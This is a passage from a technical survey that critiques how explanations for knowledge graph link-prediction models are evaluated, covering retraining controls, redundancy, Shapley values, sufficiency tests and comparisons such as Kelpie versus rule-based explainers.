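Adding random facts did almost exactly as much damage as deleting random facts. It's hard to see how both could remove evidence for the same predictions, so nearly all of this loss must come from retraining itself.

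ComplEx's random loss of 49% is puzzling because it is well above the ceiling of 32%. The ceiling is an average over all correct predictions and depends on the training settings, so it may not apply to this sample. Only 1,238 of about 20,000 test facts qualified as targets for ComplEx, presumably because the model had to rank both the head and the tail first. Alternatively, the retrained models may have differed systematically from the original. Retraining on the unchanged data would have shown whether they did.

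On WN18RR, the random loss was small for DistMult and ConvE, as it was for ComplEx. After deletions anywhere in the graph, Hits@1 was 0.95 for DistMult and 0.98 for ConvE. It was 0.87 for TransE, but that figure is based on only 15 target facts.

There is also evidence that random loss can be small on the Freebase graphs. When Rossi and colleagues deleted the facts chosen by CRIAGE and retrained ComplEx on FB15k, Hits@1 fell by only 3 points. That drop includes any loss from retraining as well as any effect of the deleted facts, so random loss in that run was at most 3 points unless the deletions happened to prevent some losses. This is an inference, since CRIAGE's facts were meant as explanations rather than as a control. With only 100 predictions, an expected loss of up to about 8% could still produce a drop this small.

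FB15k is also an easy case because of its reversed facts, but the same reasoning applies to FB15k-237, where Lonardi and colleagues saw only 2 of 50 ComplEx predictions fail after deleting CRIAGE's facts. Random loss for the same model on the same graph therefore seems to have been about half in one study and a few per cent in another. The studies used different training settings, and Bhardwaj and colleagues tested heads as well as tails, but nobody has isolated the reason for the difference. A random-loss figure from one experiment therefore can't serve as the background level for another.

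### Designing a control

A sound test measures the random loss in the same set-up as the deletion:

1. Retrain the model several times with nothing removed, using different seeds.
2. For each prediction, delete random facts about the same entity, as many as the explanation contains, and retrain several times.
3. Delete the explanations and retrain several times.
4. Compare the results prediction by prediction.

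Retraining on unchanged data shows how many predictions fail by chance. Comparing the explanation with random deletions shows whether it did better than an arbitrary choice among the entity's facts. If Mara has 20 facts, deleting any four may lower Italy's score.

The random facts should come from the same entity because random facts from elsewhere in the graph are an easier baseline to beat. For ComplEx on WN18RR, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that random deletions lowered Hits@1 by 0.07 when made anywhere in the graph and by 0.20 when made among the neighbouring facts. Entities in WN18RR have few facts, so a random choice will sometimes include the important one, which also limits the control. If Mara has only f1, f2 and f3, any random pair of facts includes at least one of the two in the explanation.

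Several seeds are necessary because all the predictions in a batch share one retrained model. If that run happens to learn a poor vector for Italy, every prediction of Italian nationality may get worse. A second run with a different seed would reveal this, whereas testing more predictions from the same run would not.

In an invented case, 8 of 100 predictions lose first place in the control and 20 lose it after the deletion of their explanations. The difference is 12 percentage points. If the two samples are treated as independent, its standard error is

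$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 \times 0.92}{100} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}} \approx 0.048$$

A rough 95% interval, the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 2.5 to 21.5 points. The explanations probably had some effect, but it could be very small, or it could be larger than the 20 points that a test without a control would have measured.

The samples are not really independent, because both contain the same 100 predictions. A paired comparison uses this. Suppose that 6 predictions failed in both runs, 2 only in the control and 14 only after the deletion. The 6 shared failures say nothing about the difference, which comes from the other 16: (14 − 2) / 100 is again 12 points. The standard error is now

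$$\frac{\sqrt{(14 + 2) - (14 - 2)^2/100}}{100} \approx 0.038$$

and the interval narrows to between 4.5 and 19.5 points. The gain comes from fragile predictions that fail in either case. Neither interval includes the variation between training runs, so with one run per condition both are too narrow.

Bhardwaj and colleagues' results for ComplEx on FB15k-237 show the same 12-point difference between the best method and random neighbouring facts. The loss rates there are close to one half, where chance variation is greatest, so the unpaired interval for 100 predictions would run from about −2 to 26 points. Counting the head and tail predictions separately would narrow it to between 2 and 22. The gap was 11 to 13 points for all four models, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but picking the best of several methods after seeing the results exaggerates the gap. On WN18RR the gap for ComplEx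 was 61 points, which is too large to raise these doubts.

A single explanation gives no group of predictions to average over, so the test has to rely on repeated runs alone. If Italy ranked first in all of 10 control runs and in 5 of 10 runs without f1 and f2, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With 6 of 10, it would be about 9%. Comparing Italy's margin over France across the runs would use more of the information. Either way, a user would need about 20 trainings to check one explanation of one prediction.

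Testing only predictions that several original runs all rank first also reduces the selection effect and takes less computation. In the example with 1,000 queries, requiring success in five runs would leave the 200 secure predictions and about 3 lucky ones, reducing random loss from 10% to below 1%.

The drawback is that stable predictions are atypical. Méroué and colleagues trained each model 20 times, left out the weakest models, and looked for queries that every remaining run got right. These made up 10% of the queries in FB15k-237. Their correct answers typically appeared 966 times with the same relation in the training data, compared with 5 times for queries that no run got right. A model can probably answer the queries that every run got right from the answer's popularity alone, so deleting facts about the head would have little effect.

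On WN18RR, by contrast, every run got 47% of the queries right, and for 98% of those the training data contained the same fact with head and tail swapped. Such predictions probably depend heavily on one fact, which would explain why random deletions did so little damage on WN18RR and well-chosen ones did so much.

### Which studies used controls

The two Kelpie comparisons lack a control, because the results tables of Rossi and colleagues and of Lonardi and colleagues compare explanation methods only with one another. Rossi and colleagues repeated theirs with 10 other samples of predictions, but this doesn't replace a control, since each new sample again consisted of predictions that started at rank 1. The five-run averages that Sun and colleagues reported for eXpath don't replace one either. Averaging makes the measured loss more precise, but every run includes the random loss, so the average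 does too.

Bhardwaj and colleagues came closest to the design above. They included random deletions both near the target and anywhere in the graph, and used the same training settings before and after deletion. But they reported one figure per method, with no spread across seeds, and did not retrain on unchanged data. Zhang and colleagues also compared their attack with random deletions.

When a study has no control, its weakest method can serve as a rough substitute, as CRIAGE does for ComplEx in the Kelpie experiments. The results for ConvE on FB15k-237 are less reassuring, because CRIAGE, Data Poisoning and single-fact Kelpie each lowered Hits@1 by exactly 0.29. CRIAGE did far worse than the other two almost everywhere else. The three methods may have chosen equally good facts here, but a random loss of nearly 0.29 from retraining would produce the same pattern. In that case, full Kelpie's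 explanations would account for only about 0.14 of its 0.43 fall. Retraining once on the unchanged data would have helped greatly in deciding between these two possibilities.

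## Redundant evidence and the test of sufficiency

Control retraining identifies drops in plausibility that the deletion did not cause. It can't detect the opposite error, in which a prediction depends on a fact but survives the fact's deletion because another fact supports the same answer.

In the Mara example, deleting the birthplace (f1) lowers Italy's score by 0.5 points, while deleting both the birthplace and the seat in parliament (f2) lowers it by 4.0. Suppose that deleting f2 alone also lowers the score by 0.5. Someone who tests the facts one at a time may conclude that the prediction hardly depends on either. The two separate drops add up to only 1.0 point. The other 3.0 points are lost only when both facts are deleted, because each fact makes up for the absence of the other.

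The problem is worse when effects are measured by rank. Deleting either f1 or f2 alone leaves Italy at rank 1, so both have an effect of zero, the same as chess (f3). This can mislead Kelpie's search, which tries larger sets in order of their members' average effect on the rank. Here all three pairs average zero, so the search has no basis for trying f1 and f2 together before the other pairs. With 20 facts there would be 190 pairs, and Kelpie might stop testing pairs before it reached the right one. Rossi and colleagues observed that facts with large joint effects usually have large individual effects too, but redundant facts are an exception.

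Sun and colleagues use relative score changes in eXpath partly because, they warn, a post-trained copy of an entity can fit its facts so closely that the predicted answer keeps rank 1 whatever they remove. Scores would at least separate f1 and f2 (0.5 each) from f3 (0.1).

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint effect among the contributors. It considers every order in which someone could delete the facts, records how much each deletion adds to the loss, and averages the results. With f1 and f2 there are two orders:

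- If f1 goes first, it costs 0.5, and f2 then costs a further 3.5.
- If f2 goes first, it costs 0.5, and f1 then costs a further 3.5.

Each fact therefore gets (0.5 + 3.5) / 2 = 2.0, and the two shares add up to the joint loss of 4.0. For a set $N$ of $n$ facts, where $v(S)$ is the loss from deleting the facts in $S$, the general formula is

$$\text{Sh}(f) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{f\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{f\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

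The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in $S$ come before $f$.

This repairs the near-zero scores, but it rests on the assumptions that every order counts equally and that the shares must add up to the joint loss. Those are reasonable rules for dividing money. As a description of a model they are more awkward, because 2.0 is not the result of any experiment. No deletion of f1, f2 or both lowers Italy's score by 2.0. The averaging also hides how the facts work together, as these invented losses show:

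| How the facts support the prediction | Loss without f1 | Loss without f2 | Loss without both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each can largely replace the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Each adds its own support | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| The prediction needs both | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Overturning the prediction requires deleting both facts in the top row but only one in the bottom row. The Shapley values are the same in every row.

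Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Twenty facts have 2²⁰ subsets, just over a million, and an exact calculation needs the loss for each. Rossi and colleagues tried replacing Kelpie's search with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. It always needed hundreds of thousands of post-trainings per prediction, compared with a few dozen or a few hundred for Kelpie. They add that most Shapley methods treat features as independent, but facts about one entity may not be. For example, someone who sits in the Italian parliament is more likely than most people to have been born in Italy. One version allows for dependence but is even slower. Shapley values are still used for other knowledge graph tasks, and *CQD-SHAP* (2025) applies them to answers to complex queries.

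### Penarth, and what partial deletions add

Rossi and colleagues found a case of redundancy in YAGO3-10. The prediction was (Penarth, located in, Wales), about a Welsh seaside town. CRIAGE and Data Poisoning explained it with the fact that Penarth is in South Wales, but a model retrained without that fact still predicted Wales. Kelpie's explanation also included two other facts, which place Penarth in Glamorgan and in the Vale of Glamorgan, and deleting all three removed the prediction.

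A single-fact test would have suggested that the location in South Wales was irrelevant. The joint deletion makes that hard to believe but doesn't refute it. Rossi and colleagues don't report what happens when only the two Glamorgan facts are deleted. If that alone removed the prediction, the South Wales fact might have contributed nothing. Showing that it did contribute would require deleting the two Glamorgan facts, finding Wales still in first place, and then seeing it lose that place when the South Wales fact is also deleted.

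Their minimality test does something similar for many explanations at once by deleting only a random part of each. If the facts in an explanation can replace one another, a partial deletion should have no effect. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, partial deletion reduced the effect of the necessary explanations on Hits@1 by between 39% and 76%. For ComplEx on WN18RR the reduction was 45%, so about 54 of the 100 predictions still lost first place, compared with 98 after the full deletions. Few predictions seem to lose first place by chance for that model and graph, so roughly half of Kelpie's explanations there probably contained at least one unnecessary fact.

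The percentages also depend on how many explanations have only one fact. Rossi and colleagues count these as minimal by definition, and dropping the only fact leaves nothing to delete, so the effect vanishes automatically. The largest reduction was for TransE on WN18RR, where explanations averaged 1.67 facts, and the smallest was for ComplEx on FB15k-237, where they averaged 3.83. The test would be more informative if it left out one-fact explanations and dropped a single fact at a time from the rest.

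### Predictions that need none of the entity's facts

Deleting all the facts about Mara that support the prediction leaves no redundant evidence to sustain it. Some predictions on FB15k-237 may remain plausible even then, because the dataset makes them easy regardless of the entity's own facts.

Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo (2021), in *Knowledge graph embeddings or bias graph embeddings?*, defined three types of sample selection bias, which arises when the facts in a dataset are an unrepresentative sample. They estimated how common each type is in the five standard datasets, tested nine link prediction systems, and found that the models learn all three types. *Tracing the impact of bias in link prediction* reports over-represented entities and relations in all seven datasets it covers, including FB15k-237, and finds that this over-representation improves TransE's reported accuracy.

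DistMult's formula shows how such a bias could work. For a head with the vector $(a, b)$, the vectors in the Mara example give Italy a score of $3a + 2b$ and France $a + 4b$, so Italy scores higher only if $a$ is larger than $b$. If Italians are so common in the graph that training gives Italy the vector (6, 2) instead of (3, 1), Italy's score becomes $6a + 4b$, which is higher than France's for every head with a positive first coordinate. If deleting f1 and f2 then moves Mara's vector to (0.5, 1.25), as before, Italy scores 8.0 and France 5.5, so the model still predicts Italy.

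A near-zero effect for a single fact can therefore mean either that the entity has plenty of other evidence or that the prediction doesn't depend on facts about the entity. Deleting larger sets of facts helps distinguish the two cases. If Italy still ranks first when the chess fact is the only one left about Mara, the support for that prediction probably comes from elsewhere in the graph. The accurate explanation would then be that none of the facts about Mara matters much, but Kelpie still returns its best set.

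### Training on the explanation alone

Redundancy is less of an obstacle if the test keeps the explanation instead of removing it. If f1 and f2 are each enough for the prediction, each passes regardless of the other. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), who present *GRainsaCK*, a software library for comparing explanation methods, note that researchers mostly evaluate explanations by retraining the model with the explanation's facts removed, added or isolated, and that the procedure and metrics vary with the explanation method.

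Isolating the facts matches the strict definition of sufficiency. Lonardi and colleagues define a sufficient explanation as the smallest non-empty set of training facts for which training a model on that set alone changes the prediction's rank as little as possible.

This test isn't meaningful for embedding models. If DistMult were trained only on f1, (Mara, born in, Turin), it would learn vectors for Mara, Turin and "born in". The relation "nationality" would never occur in training, so its vector would keep its random starting values, and Italy would appear only occasionally, as a false answer. In a graph the size of FB15k-237, Italy would rank near 7,000 on average. Adding f2 or (Turin, located in, Italy) wouldn't help, because "nationality" would still be untrained. The model learns what nationality means from facts about other people, and a short explanation can't include enough of them.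 A graph neural network that imitates the embedding model can process a small set of facts on its own, but some of the information it uses may come from vectors trained on the whole graph.

### Kelpie's substitute: copying facts to other entities

Kelpie adds facts instead of isolating them. Rossi and colleagues call a set of facts sufficient if giving the same facts to other entities makes the model predict the same tail for them. In their example, adding (Xi Jinping, president of, USA) to the training data might be enough to change Xi's predicted nationality to American. For (Mara, nationality, Italy), the search works as follows:

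1. It draws 10 random entities for which the model does not rank Italy first. One might be Kenji, for whom Italy has rank 11.
2. It takes a candidate explanation, such as f1, and replaces Mara with Kenji, which gives (Kenji, born in, Turin).
3. It post-trains one copy of Kenji on Kenji's own facts and another on those facts plus the new one.
4. It divides the improvement in Italy's rank by the largest possible improvement. If Italy rises from rank 11 to rank 2, the result is (11 − 2) / (11 − 1) = 0.9.
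5. It averages this number over the 10 entities and accepts the candidate if the average reaches 0.9. Otherwise it tries other candidates, with up to four facts.

The final evaluation adds the chosen facts to the training data for all 10 entities in each of the 100 predictions and retrains the model. It then counts how many of the 1,000 entities now have the desired tail ranked first, which Rossi and colleagues call a conversion. The acceptance rule is more lenient. Kenji contributes 0.9 even though Italy is only second, and an entity for which Italy rose from rank 5,001 to 501 would contribute just as much.

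For ComplEx, the gains over the 1,000 entities were:

| Source of the added facts | FB15k-237: gain in Hits@1 | FB15k-237: gain in MRR | WN18RR: gain in Hits@1 | WN18RR: gain in MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 0.377 | 0.490 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Kelpie, single fact | 0.320 | 0.408 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Data Poisoning | 0.245 | 0.334 | 0.836 | 0.878 |
| CRIAGE | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0.147 |

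Chance seems to matter much less here than in the deletion test. If the model does not already rank Italy first for an entity, retraining alone is unlikely to move it there, and CRIAGE's gain of 0.035 on FB15k-237 suggests that this rarely happened.

Each of Kelpie's sufficient explanations for ComplEx on WN18RR is a single fact, so both versions of Kelpie have the same results. That fact is probably often the prediction in reverse, since Rossi and colleagues note that WN18RR's test facts seem predictable only when the training data contain their reverse. For example, a model might predict that "decide" is related to "decision" because it trained on the fact that "decision" is related to "decide". Adding (decision, related to, table) would then make it predict (table, related to, decision). The explanation is correct, but it shows little more than that the model has learned the relation is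 symmetric.

Converting entities is harder in FB15k-237, where an entity appears in about 37 training facts on average, as head or tail, compared with about four in WN18RR. A few new facts must therefore outweigh many old ones. Kelpie used 2.51 facts on average and still failed to convert 62% of the entities.

The lengths of the explanations are also consistent with redundancy. On WN18RR, one fact is enough to produce a prediction, but Kelpie's necessary explanations for the same model contain 3.16 facts on average. If several facts are each enough, all of them must be removed before the prediction fails. Rossi and colleagues write that necessary explanations are always longer than sufficient ones, but in their figures this is true for 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, with one tie. In the other two, TransE and ConvE on FB15k-237, the sufficient explanations are longer, presumably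 because converting an entity that already has many facts takes more than one addition.

Combining facts can matter for sufficiency too. To explain the prediction that the actor Utpal Dutt is Indian, the other methods offered only the fact that he was married, and adding this fact to other people didn't lead the model to predict that they were Indian. Kelpie combined his residence in Kolkata, his Hindu faith, and his Indian and Bengali ethnicity, and adding these facts to other people did lead to that prediction.

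### Few targets, cut paths and a ceiling on the score

Lonardi and colleagues object that 10 target entities are too few because they make up less than 0.1% of the entities in datasets such as FB15k-237. The percentage matters little, because a random sample of 10 is about equally informative whether it comes from a thousand entities or a million. But 10 is a small sample for judging a single explanation. If an explanation converts 8 of 10 entities, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The averages over 1,000 entities are much more precise.

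A more serious weakness is that Kelpie searches for the explanation that works best on 10 entities, and the evaluation then uses the same 10. The full retraining makes the evaluation somewhat independent of the search, but an explanation could still suit those 10 entities better than others. Copying it to 10 new entities would be a fairer test.

Lonardi and colleagues also criticise the substitute for leaving out part of some explanations. Their example is the prediction (Paris, city in, Europe) in a small graph with three facts: Paris is located in Île-de-France, Île-de-France in France, and France in Europe. Under the strict definition, the whole path is a sufficient explanation. Kelpie can return only the first fact, because the other two don't mention Paris and so contain nothing to replace with another entity. Adding the fact that another city is located in Île-de-France may well make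 the model predict that the city is in Europe, but only because the other two facts are still in the training data.

The omission matters to anyone who wants to know what the model could predict from the explanation alone. For example, Lonardi and colleagues expect users to ask whether a model trained only on an interaction between two proteins would still predict that the first protein activates an enzyme. Users can't find this out by copying facts to other proteins.

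Sun and colleagues similarly criticize methods that look only at facts attached to the head or tail. In their graph of materials, one path explains the prediction that a material has dichloromethane as its solvent by showing that the same paper reports another material that uses it. The first step alone, that the material appears in a certain paper, would tell a chemist very little. eXpath still deletes only facts attached to the head or tail, but it shows the path that led it to select each one.

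Even a perfect method might not reach a perfect score. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) study graph and text classifiers, and call an explanation sufficient if every input that contains it gets the same label. They prove that a method can always supply such explanations only if no input is contained in another input with a different label. For example, the text "great" is positive, but it is contained in "not great", which is negative, so neither "great" nor any part of it guarantees a positive label. Nine of the ten datasets they examined contain such inputs, which make up 14% of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules.

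Kelpie's substitute resembles this definition, since it adds the explanation to other entities' facts and checks whether the prediction follows. Suppose the model has only one fact about Luca, that he was born in Turin, and predicts from it that he is Italian. Chiara was also born in Turin, but she sits in the French parliament, and the model predicts that she is French. A birthplace in Turin therefore doesn't guarantee the prediction for everyone, even though it is the only fact behind Luca's. Some of the failed conversions on FB15k-237 may reflect this kind of limit, although Weinbauer and colleagues did not measure it for link prediction.

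They also analyse a weaker requirement, deletion sufficiency, under which the label only has to survive the removal of material outside the explanation. Some explanation always meets this requirement, because the whole input does, but it may be uninformative. For example, a single node is a deletion-sufficient explanation for why a graph has no cycles, since removing parts of a graph never creates one. The biased predictions on FB15k-237 have the same problem. If the model predicts Italian nationality for nearly everyone, it will still predict it for Mara when only the chess fact is kept, so that fact looks sufficient. Kelpie's substitute avoids this by choosing target entities for which the model does not already make the prediction.

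### How a shortest explanation can have zero faithfulness

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that redundancy can reduce the faithfulness of a minimal sufficient explanation to zero. The result concerns graph neural networks that give a whole graph one label. A minimal sufficient explanation here is a smallest part of the graph that gets the same label as the whole when the classifier is given only that part.

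Their measure of faithfulness combines sufficiency and necessity. Let $p_{\text{out}}$ be the probability that the label changes after a random alteration of the graph outside the explanation, and $p_{\text{in}}$ the probability that it changes after a random alteration of the explanation itself. Then

$$\text{Suf} = e^{-p_{\text{out}}}, \qquad \text{Nec} = 1 - e^{-p_{\text{in}}}, \qquad \text{Faith} = \frac{2\,\text{Suf}\cdot\text{Nec}}{\text{Suf}+\text{Nec}}$$

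Faith is the harmonic mean of the other two, so it is zero whenever either of them is zero.

The proof uses a very simple classifier that labels a graph positive if it has at least one edge. In a triangle, any single edge is a minimal explanation, because it gets a positive label by itself. While that edge remains, no change to the other two can alter the label, so $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0 and Suf is 1. But deleting the edge leaves the other two, so the label is still positive. Therefore $p_{\text{in}}$ and Nec are both 0, and so is the faithfulness.

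The result depends on the evidence being redundant. If the graph had only one edge, deleting it would change the label, and Nec would be 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63, the highest value the formula allows. The result also depends on requiring necessity, since someone who requires only sufficiency would give the single edge the top score. Finally, it depends on counting only changes of label. The corresponding measure for Mara is whether Italy stays first, and by that measure f1 has zero necessity. Deleting f1 does lower the score, though only by 0.5.

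The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Azzolin and colleagues also prove a result in favour of minimal explanations. When the task is to detect whether a graph contains a certain pattern, a minimal explanation of a positive label keeps that label no matter how much of the remaining graph is added back. This can fail for other tasks. If the classifier checks that no node is isolated, a single edge gets a positive label by itself, but adding back a third node without its edges changes the label. A single edge is a minimal explanation both for this classifier and for the one that looks for any edge, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

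All of this concerns models that take the graph as input when they predict, where deletion means masking. Azzolin and colleagues expect their findings to apply to many post-hoc methods, since those also search for the smallest subgraph that explains a prediction, but they prove nothing about retrained embedding models. The same reasoning extends easily to those models, though. If f1 and f2 are each enough to keep Italy ranked first, then f1 alone is a shortest sufficient explanation, and deleting it does not change the prediction.

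A benchmark that rewards the shortest sufficient explanation would therefore prefer f1 to the pair, and its users would not learn that f2 is also sufficient on its own. Kelpie's necessary explanations are also meant to be as short as possible, but they avoid this problem because removing them must overturn the prediction. A fixed limit on length can still make them fail, since a method that may return only one fact cannot give the right answer for Penarth.

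Rewarding completeness can lead to long explanations. For the classifier that looks for any edge, the most faithful explanation is the entire graph. Likewise, if Mara had 20 facts and each was enough to keep Italy first, the necessary explanation would have to list them all. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) argues for brevity because a minimal sufficient set lets people concentrate on the essential reason for a result. It cites earlier research in which people predicted a model's decisions more accurately after seeing several such explanations than after seeing a weight for every feature.

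Offering several short explanations seems the best solution when the list is manageable. For Mara, the list would contain two single-fact explanations, f1 and f2, each marked as sufficient on its own. The reader can then see that deleting only one of them will not overturn the prediction. If the list is complete, the reader can also see that a deletion must include at least one fact from every explanation to overturn it.

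## What a score drop shows about how the model works

Suppose someone tests the explanation of Mara's nationality with every precaution. They retrain the model 10 times on unchanged data, and Italy ranks first every time. They retrain it 10 times without the birthplace (f1) and the seat in parliament (f2), and Italy never ranks first. People might take this result as support for any of four claims:

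1. The outcome of training depended on f1 and f2.
2. The trained model uses f1 and f2 in a particular way, for instance by applying a rule that people born in Italian cities are Italian.
3. f1 and f2 are specific evidence for Mara's nationality, and not just facts that hold up every prediction about Mara.
4. f1 and f2 are the reason why Mara is Italian.

The experiment supports the claim about training almost by definition, because it compares models trained with and without the two facts. It doesn't establish any of the other claims by itself.

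A score drop doesn't show why something is true in the real world. If Mara is in fact French, there is no reason why she is Italian, but the test would give exactly the same result. Lonardi and colleagues point out that explainers measure how strongly facts affect a prediction without taking into account what the facts mean. In *From Latent to Lucid*, Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2024) give an example in which DistMult predicts that an actor's net worth is measured in US dollars. Their explainer, KGEPrisma, gives three of the actor's films, whose budgets were in dollars, as the explanation. The budgets are reasonable evidence, but they don't cause the actor's net worth to be measured in dollars, since both facts presumably reflect a career in American film.

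The experiment also doesn't show how the model gets from f1 and f2 to Italy, since a learned rule and mere closeness between vectors could produce the same drop. Conversely, a mechanism can be fairly clear even when no deletion has much effect. Wehner and colleagues found that TransE's top predictions on FB15k-237 were mostly loops, such as a triple linking Kansas City to itself. No explainer lowered these predictions much more than plain retraining did. Wehner and colleagues suggest that TransE memorizes the loops, but its formula offers a simpler explanation. When the head and the tail are the same, head plus relation minus tail leaves only the relation's vector. If that vector is close to zero, every entity ranks near the top of its own list of predictions, whatever the graph contains about it.

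### An explainer without access to the model

If a method can pass the deletion test without any access to the model, then passing is weak evidence about how the model works. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, built such a method, which appears in Lonardi and colleagues' comparison as the AnyBURL Explainer. It uses only the training data:

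1. A program called AnyBURL spends 100 seconds learning short rules from the graph. Each rule has a confidence, which is the share of its predictions that are correct.
2. For a given prediction, the method finds the rules that lead to it and takes the most confident one.
3. It looks up the one or two training facts that the rule needs. If there are two, it picks one of them at random to delete.

For example, a rule with a confidence of 0.76 derives the prediction that the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro is Japanese from the facts that she was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan.

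Betz and colleagues compared this method with seven others that use the model's vectors or gradients. They deleted one fact for each of 100 predictions that the model had ranked first for both head and tail, and averaged the results over five runs. They also included the control that the Kelpie comparisons lack, retraining on unchanged data. Hits@1 was 1.0 before the deletions and fell to these values:

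| Deleted fact | WN18RR: ComplEx | WN18RR: DistMult | WN18RR: ConvE | FB15k-237: ComplEx | FB15k-237: DistMult | FB15k-237: ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (retraining only) | 0.972 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.773 | 0.795 | 0.762 |
| Random neighbouring fact | 0.880 | 0.906 | 0.895 | 0.810 | 0.796 | 0.755 |
| Chosen by rules | 0.197 | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.735 | 0.734 | 0.684 |
| Chosen by the best method with model access | 0.193 | 0.152 | 0.122 | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.682 |

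The rules come within 0.015 of the best rival method in every column, though which method that is varies by column. On WN18RR, both the rules and the best rival reduce performance far more than the controls do. On FB15k-237, even the best method lowers Hits@1 by only 4 to 8 points more than retraining alone, so a tie there is weak evidence about either method.

The rule-based method has performed reasonably well in tests since 2022. Sun and colleagues tested it in 2024 on 12 combinations of model and graph, deleting one fact per prediction. It lowered the MRR by 49% on average, compared with 45% for Data Poisoning and 38% for single-fact Kelpie. However, it did worse than both of those methods in Lonardi and colleagues' replication on FB15k-237.

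### A faulty filter in the earlier results

The table also shows that random deletions have less effect than earlier results suggested. Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported that 49% of ComplEx's predictions on FB15k-237 lost first place after random deletions. Betz and colleagues, using the same code, traced much of this kind of loss to how it calculated filtered ranks after a deletion. The code removed the deleted facts, and all test facts outside the 100 targets, from the list of known right answers.

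In the Marie Curie example, removing Polish citizenship from the list makes Poland a competing answer again, so France falls to rank 2 even if the model hasn't changed. In one demonstration, altering only the list, without retraining, lowered Hits@1 from 1.0 to 0.605. Retraining after an actual attack lowered it only a little further, to 0.475.

With the list left intact, ComplEx loses 23% of its predictions on FB15k-237 through plain retraining, so retraining accounts for less than half of the original 49%. The 23% is also below the 32% upper limit derived from repeated trainings of the same model, which the 49% exceeded.

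### Simple similarity measures

Bhardwaj and colleagues' main finding supports the same conclusion as the success of the rules. They tried several ways of choosing which fact to delete, from influence functions to simpler measures that only compare vectors. For DistMult, the simplest measures multiply a triple's three vectors coordinate by coordinate, without summing the products into a score. This gives a vector for the whole triple, and the method deletes the neighbouring fact whose vector is most similar to the prediction's.

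For Mara, the prediction's vector is (6, 2), and the vectors of f1 (birthplace), f2 (seat in parliament) and f3 (chess) are (4, 1), (2, 2) and (−2, 3). Their cosine similarities to the prediction, which compare only direction, are 0.997, 0.89 and −0.26. The method would therefore delete the birthplace, without estimating the effect of training without it.

This was enough to match or beat influence functions on most models. For DistMult on WN18RR, Hits@1 fell to 0.16 with cosine similarity, 0.19 with influence functions and 0.82 with random neighbouring facts. On FB15k-237, it also fell further with cosine similarity (0.39) than with influence functions (0.44). These scores were computed with the faulty filter, which may favour similarity measures because they tend to pick facts like the Polish citizenship. But Betz and colleagues got nearly the same result for DistMult on WN18RR with the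 correct filter (0.165).

ConvE on WN18RR is the exception. In the corrected experiment, deleting the facts chosen by cosine similarity between the model's triple vectors left Hits@1 at 0.981, barely below plain retraining. Deleting the facts chosen by the rules, which don't use the model, lowered it to 0.123. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute ConvE's different behaviour to its extra layers, which make the triple vectors a poor guide to influence.

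WN18RR may be too easy a dataset to separate good explainers from bad ones. Many of Betz and colleagues' targets in it again had their reverse in the training data, and any sensible method will pick that reverse as the explanation, whether or not the method reveals anything about the model.

### Have the models learned the rules?

These results may mean that embedding models have largely learned the same regularities as AnyBURL. Betz and colleagues start from this assumption and take their results as a sign that symbolic rules can partly explain the models. For DistMult and reversed facts, this is literally true because the model is symmetric, so training on a triple automatically raises the score of its reverse.

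The evidence is weaker for longer rules. In TransE, the rule that someone born in a city has the nationality of the city's country would hold if the vectors for "born in" and "located in" added up to the vector for "nationality". *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021) tests this by freezing TransE's relation vectors and training only the entity vectors, which should make rules much harder to learn. The results cast doubt on whether rules explain the model's success, and the paper suggests that clusters of related entities might explain it instead. Mashkova and Hoehndorf also found that models can rank facts accurately without following the logic of the data, though their study covered formal ontologies and a stricter kind of rule.

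The other reading is that an explainer can pass the test by finding useful data, however the model uses it. If f1 were the only fact relevant to Mara's nationality, a rule learner, DistMult and a human reader would all need it. Deleting it would make all three predict worse, so an explainer that found it would pass the test without any information about which of them it was explaining.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, ConvE predicted that the film *Porco Rosso* comes from Japan. The rule-based method gave the film's genre, anime, as the explanation, with a confidence of 0.846, but deleting that fact had no effect. Deleting the fact that the film is in Japanese lowered the prediction's MRR by 73%. So a sensible rule can fail the test. But the genre fact may only have been redundant, and the language fact is also useful evidence of the film's origin, so this example doesn't establish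 whether a score drop shows how the model works.

Both readings are probably partly right, and a tie in the deletion test can't show how much of each is true. An explainer that ignores the model may still describe it correctly. One can tell by looking at models that should need different explanations.

### Trying one model's explanation on another

The most useful evidence comes from Wehner and colleagues, who ran the rule-based method and its rivals on Kinship, a small graph of family relations. They tested 30 top-ranked predictions per model and averaged 10 runs. Hits@1 after deletion and retraining was:

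| Source of the explanations | TransE | DistMult | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (retraining only) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Kelpie | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Data Poisoning | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.61 |

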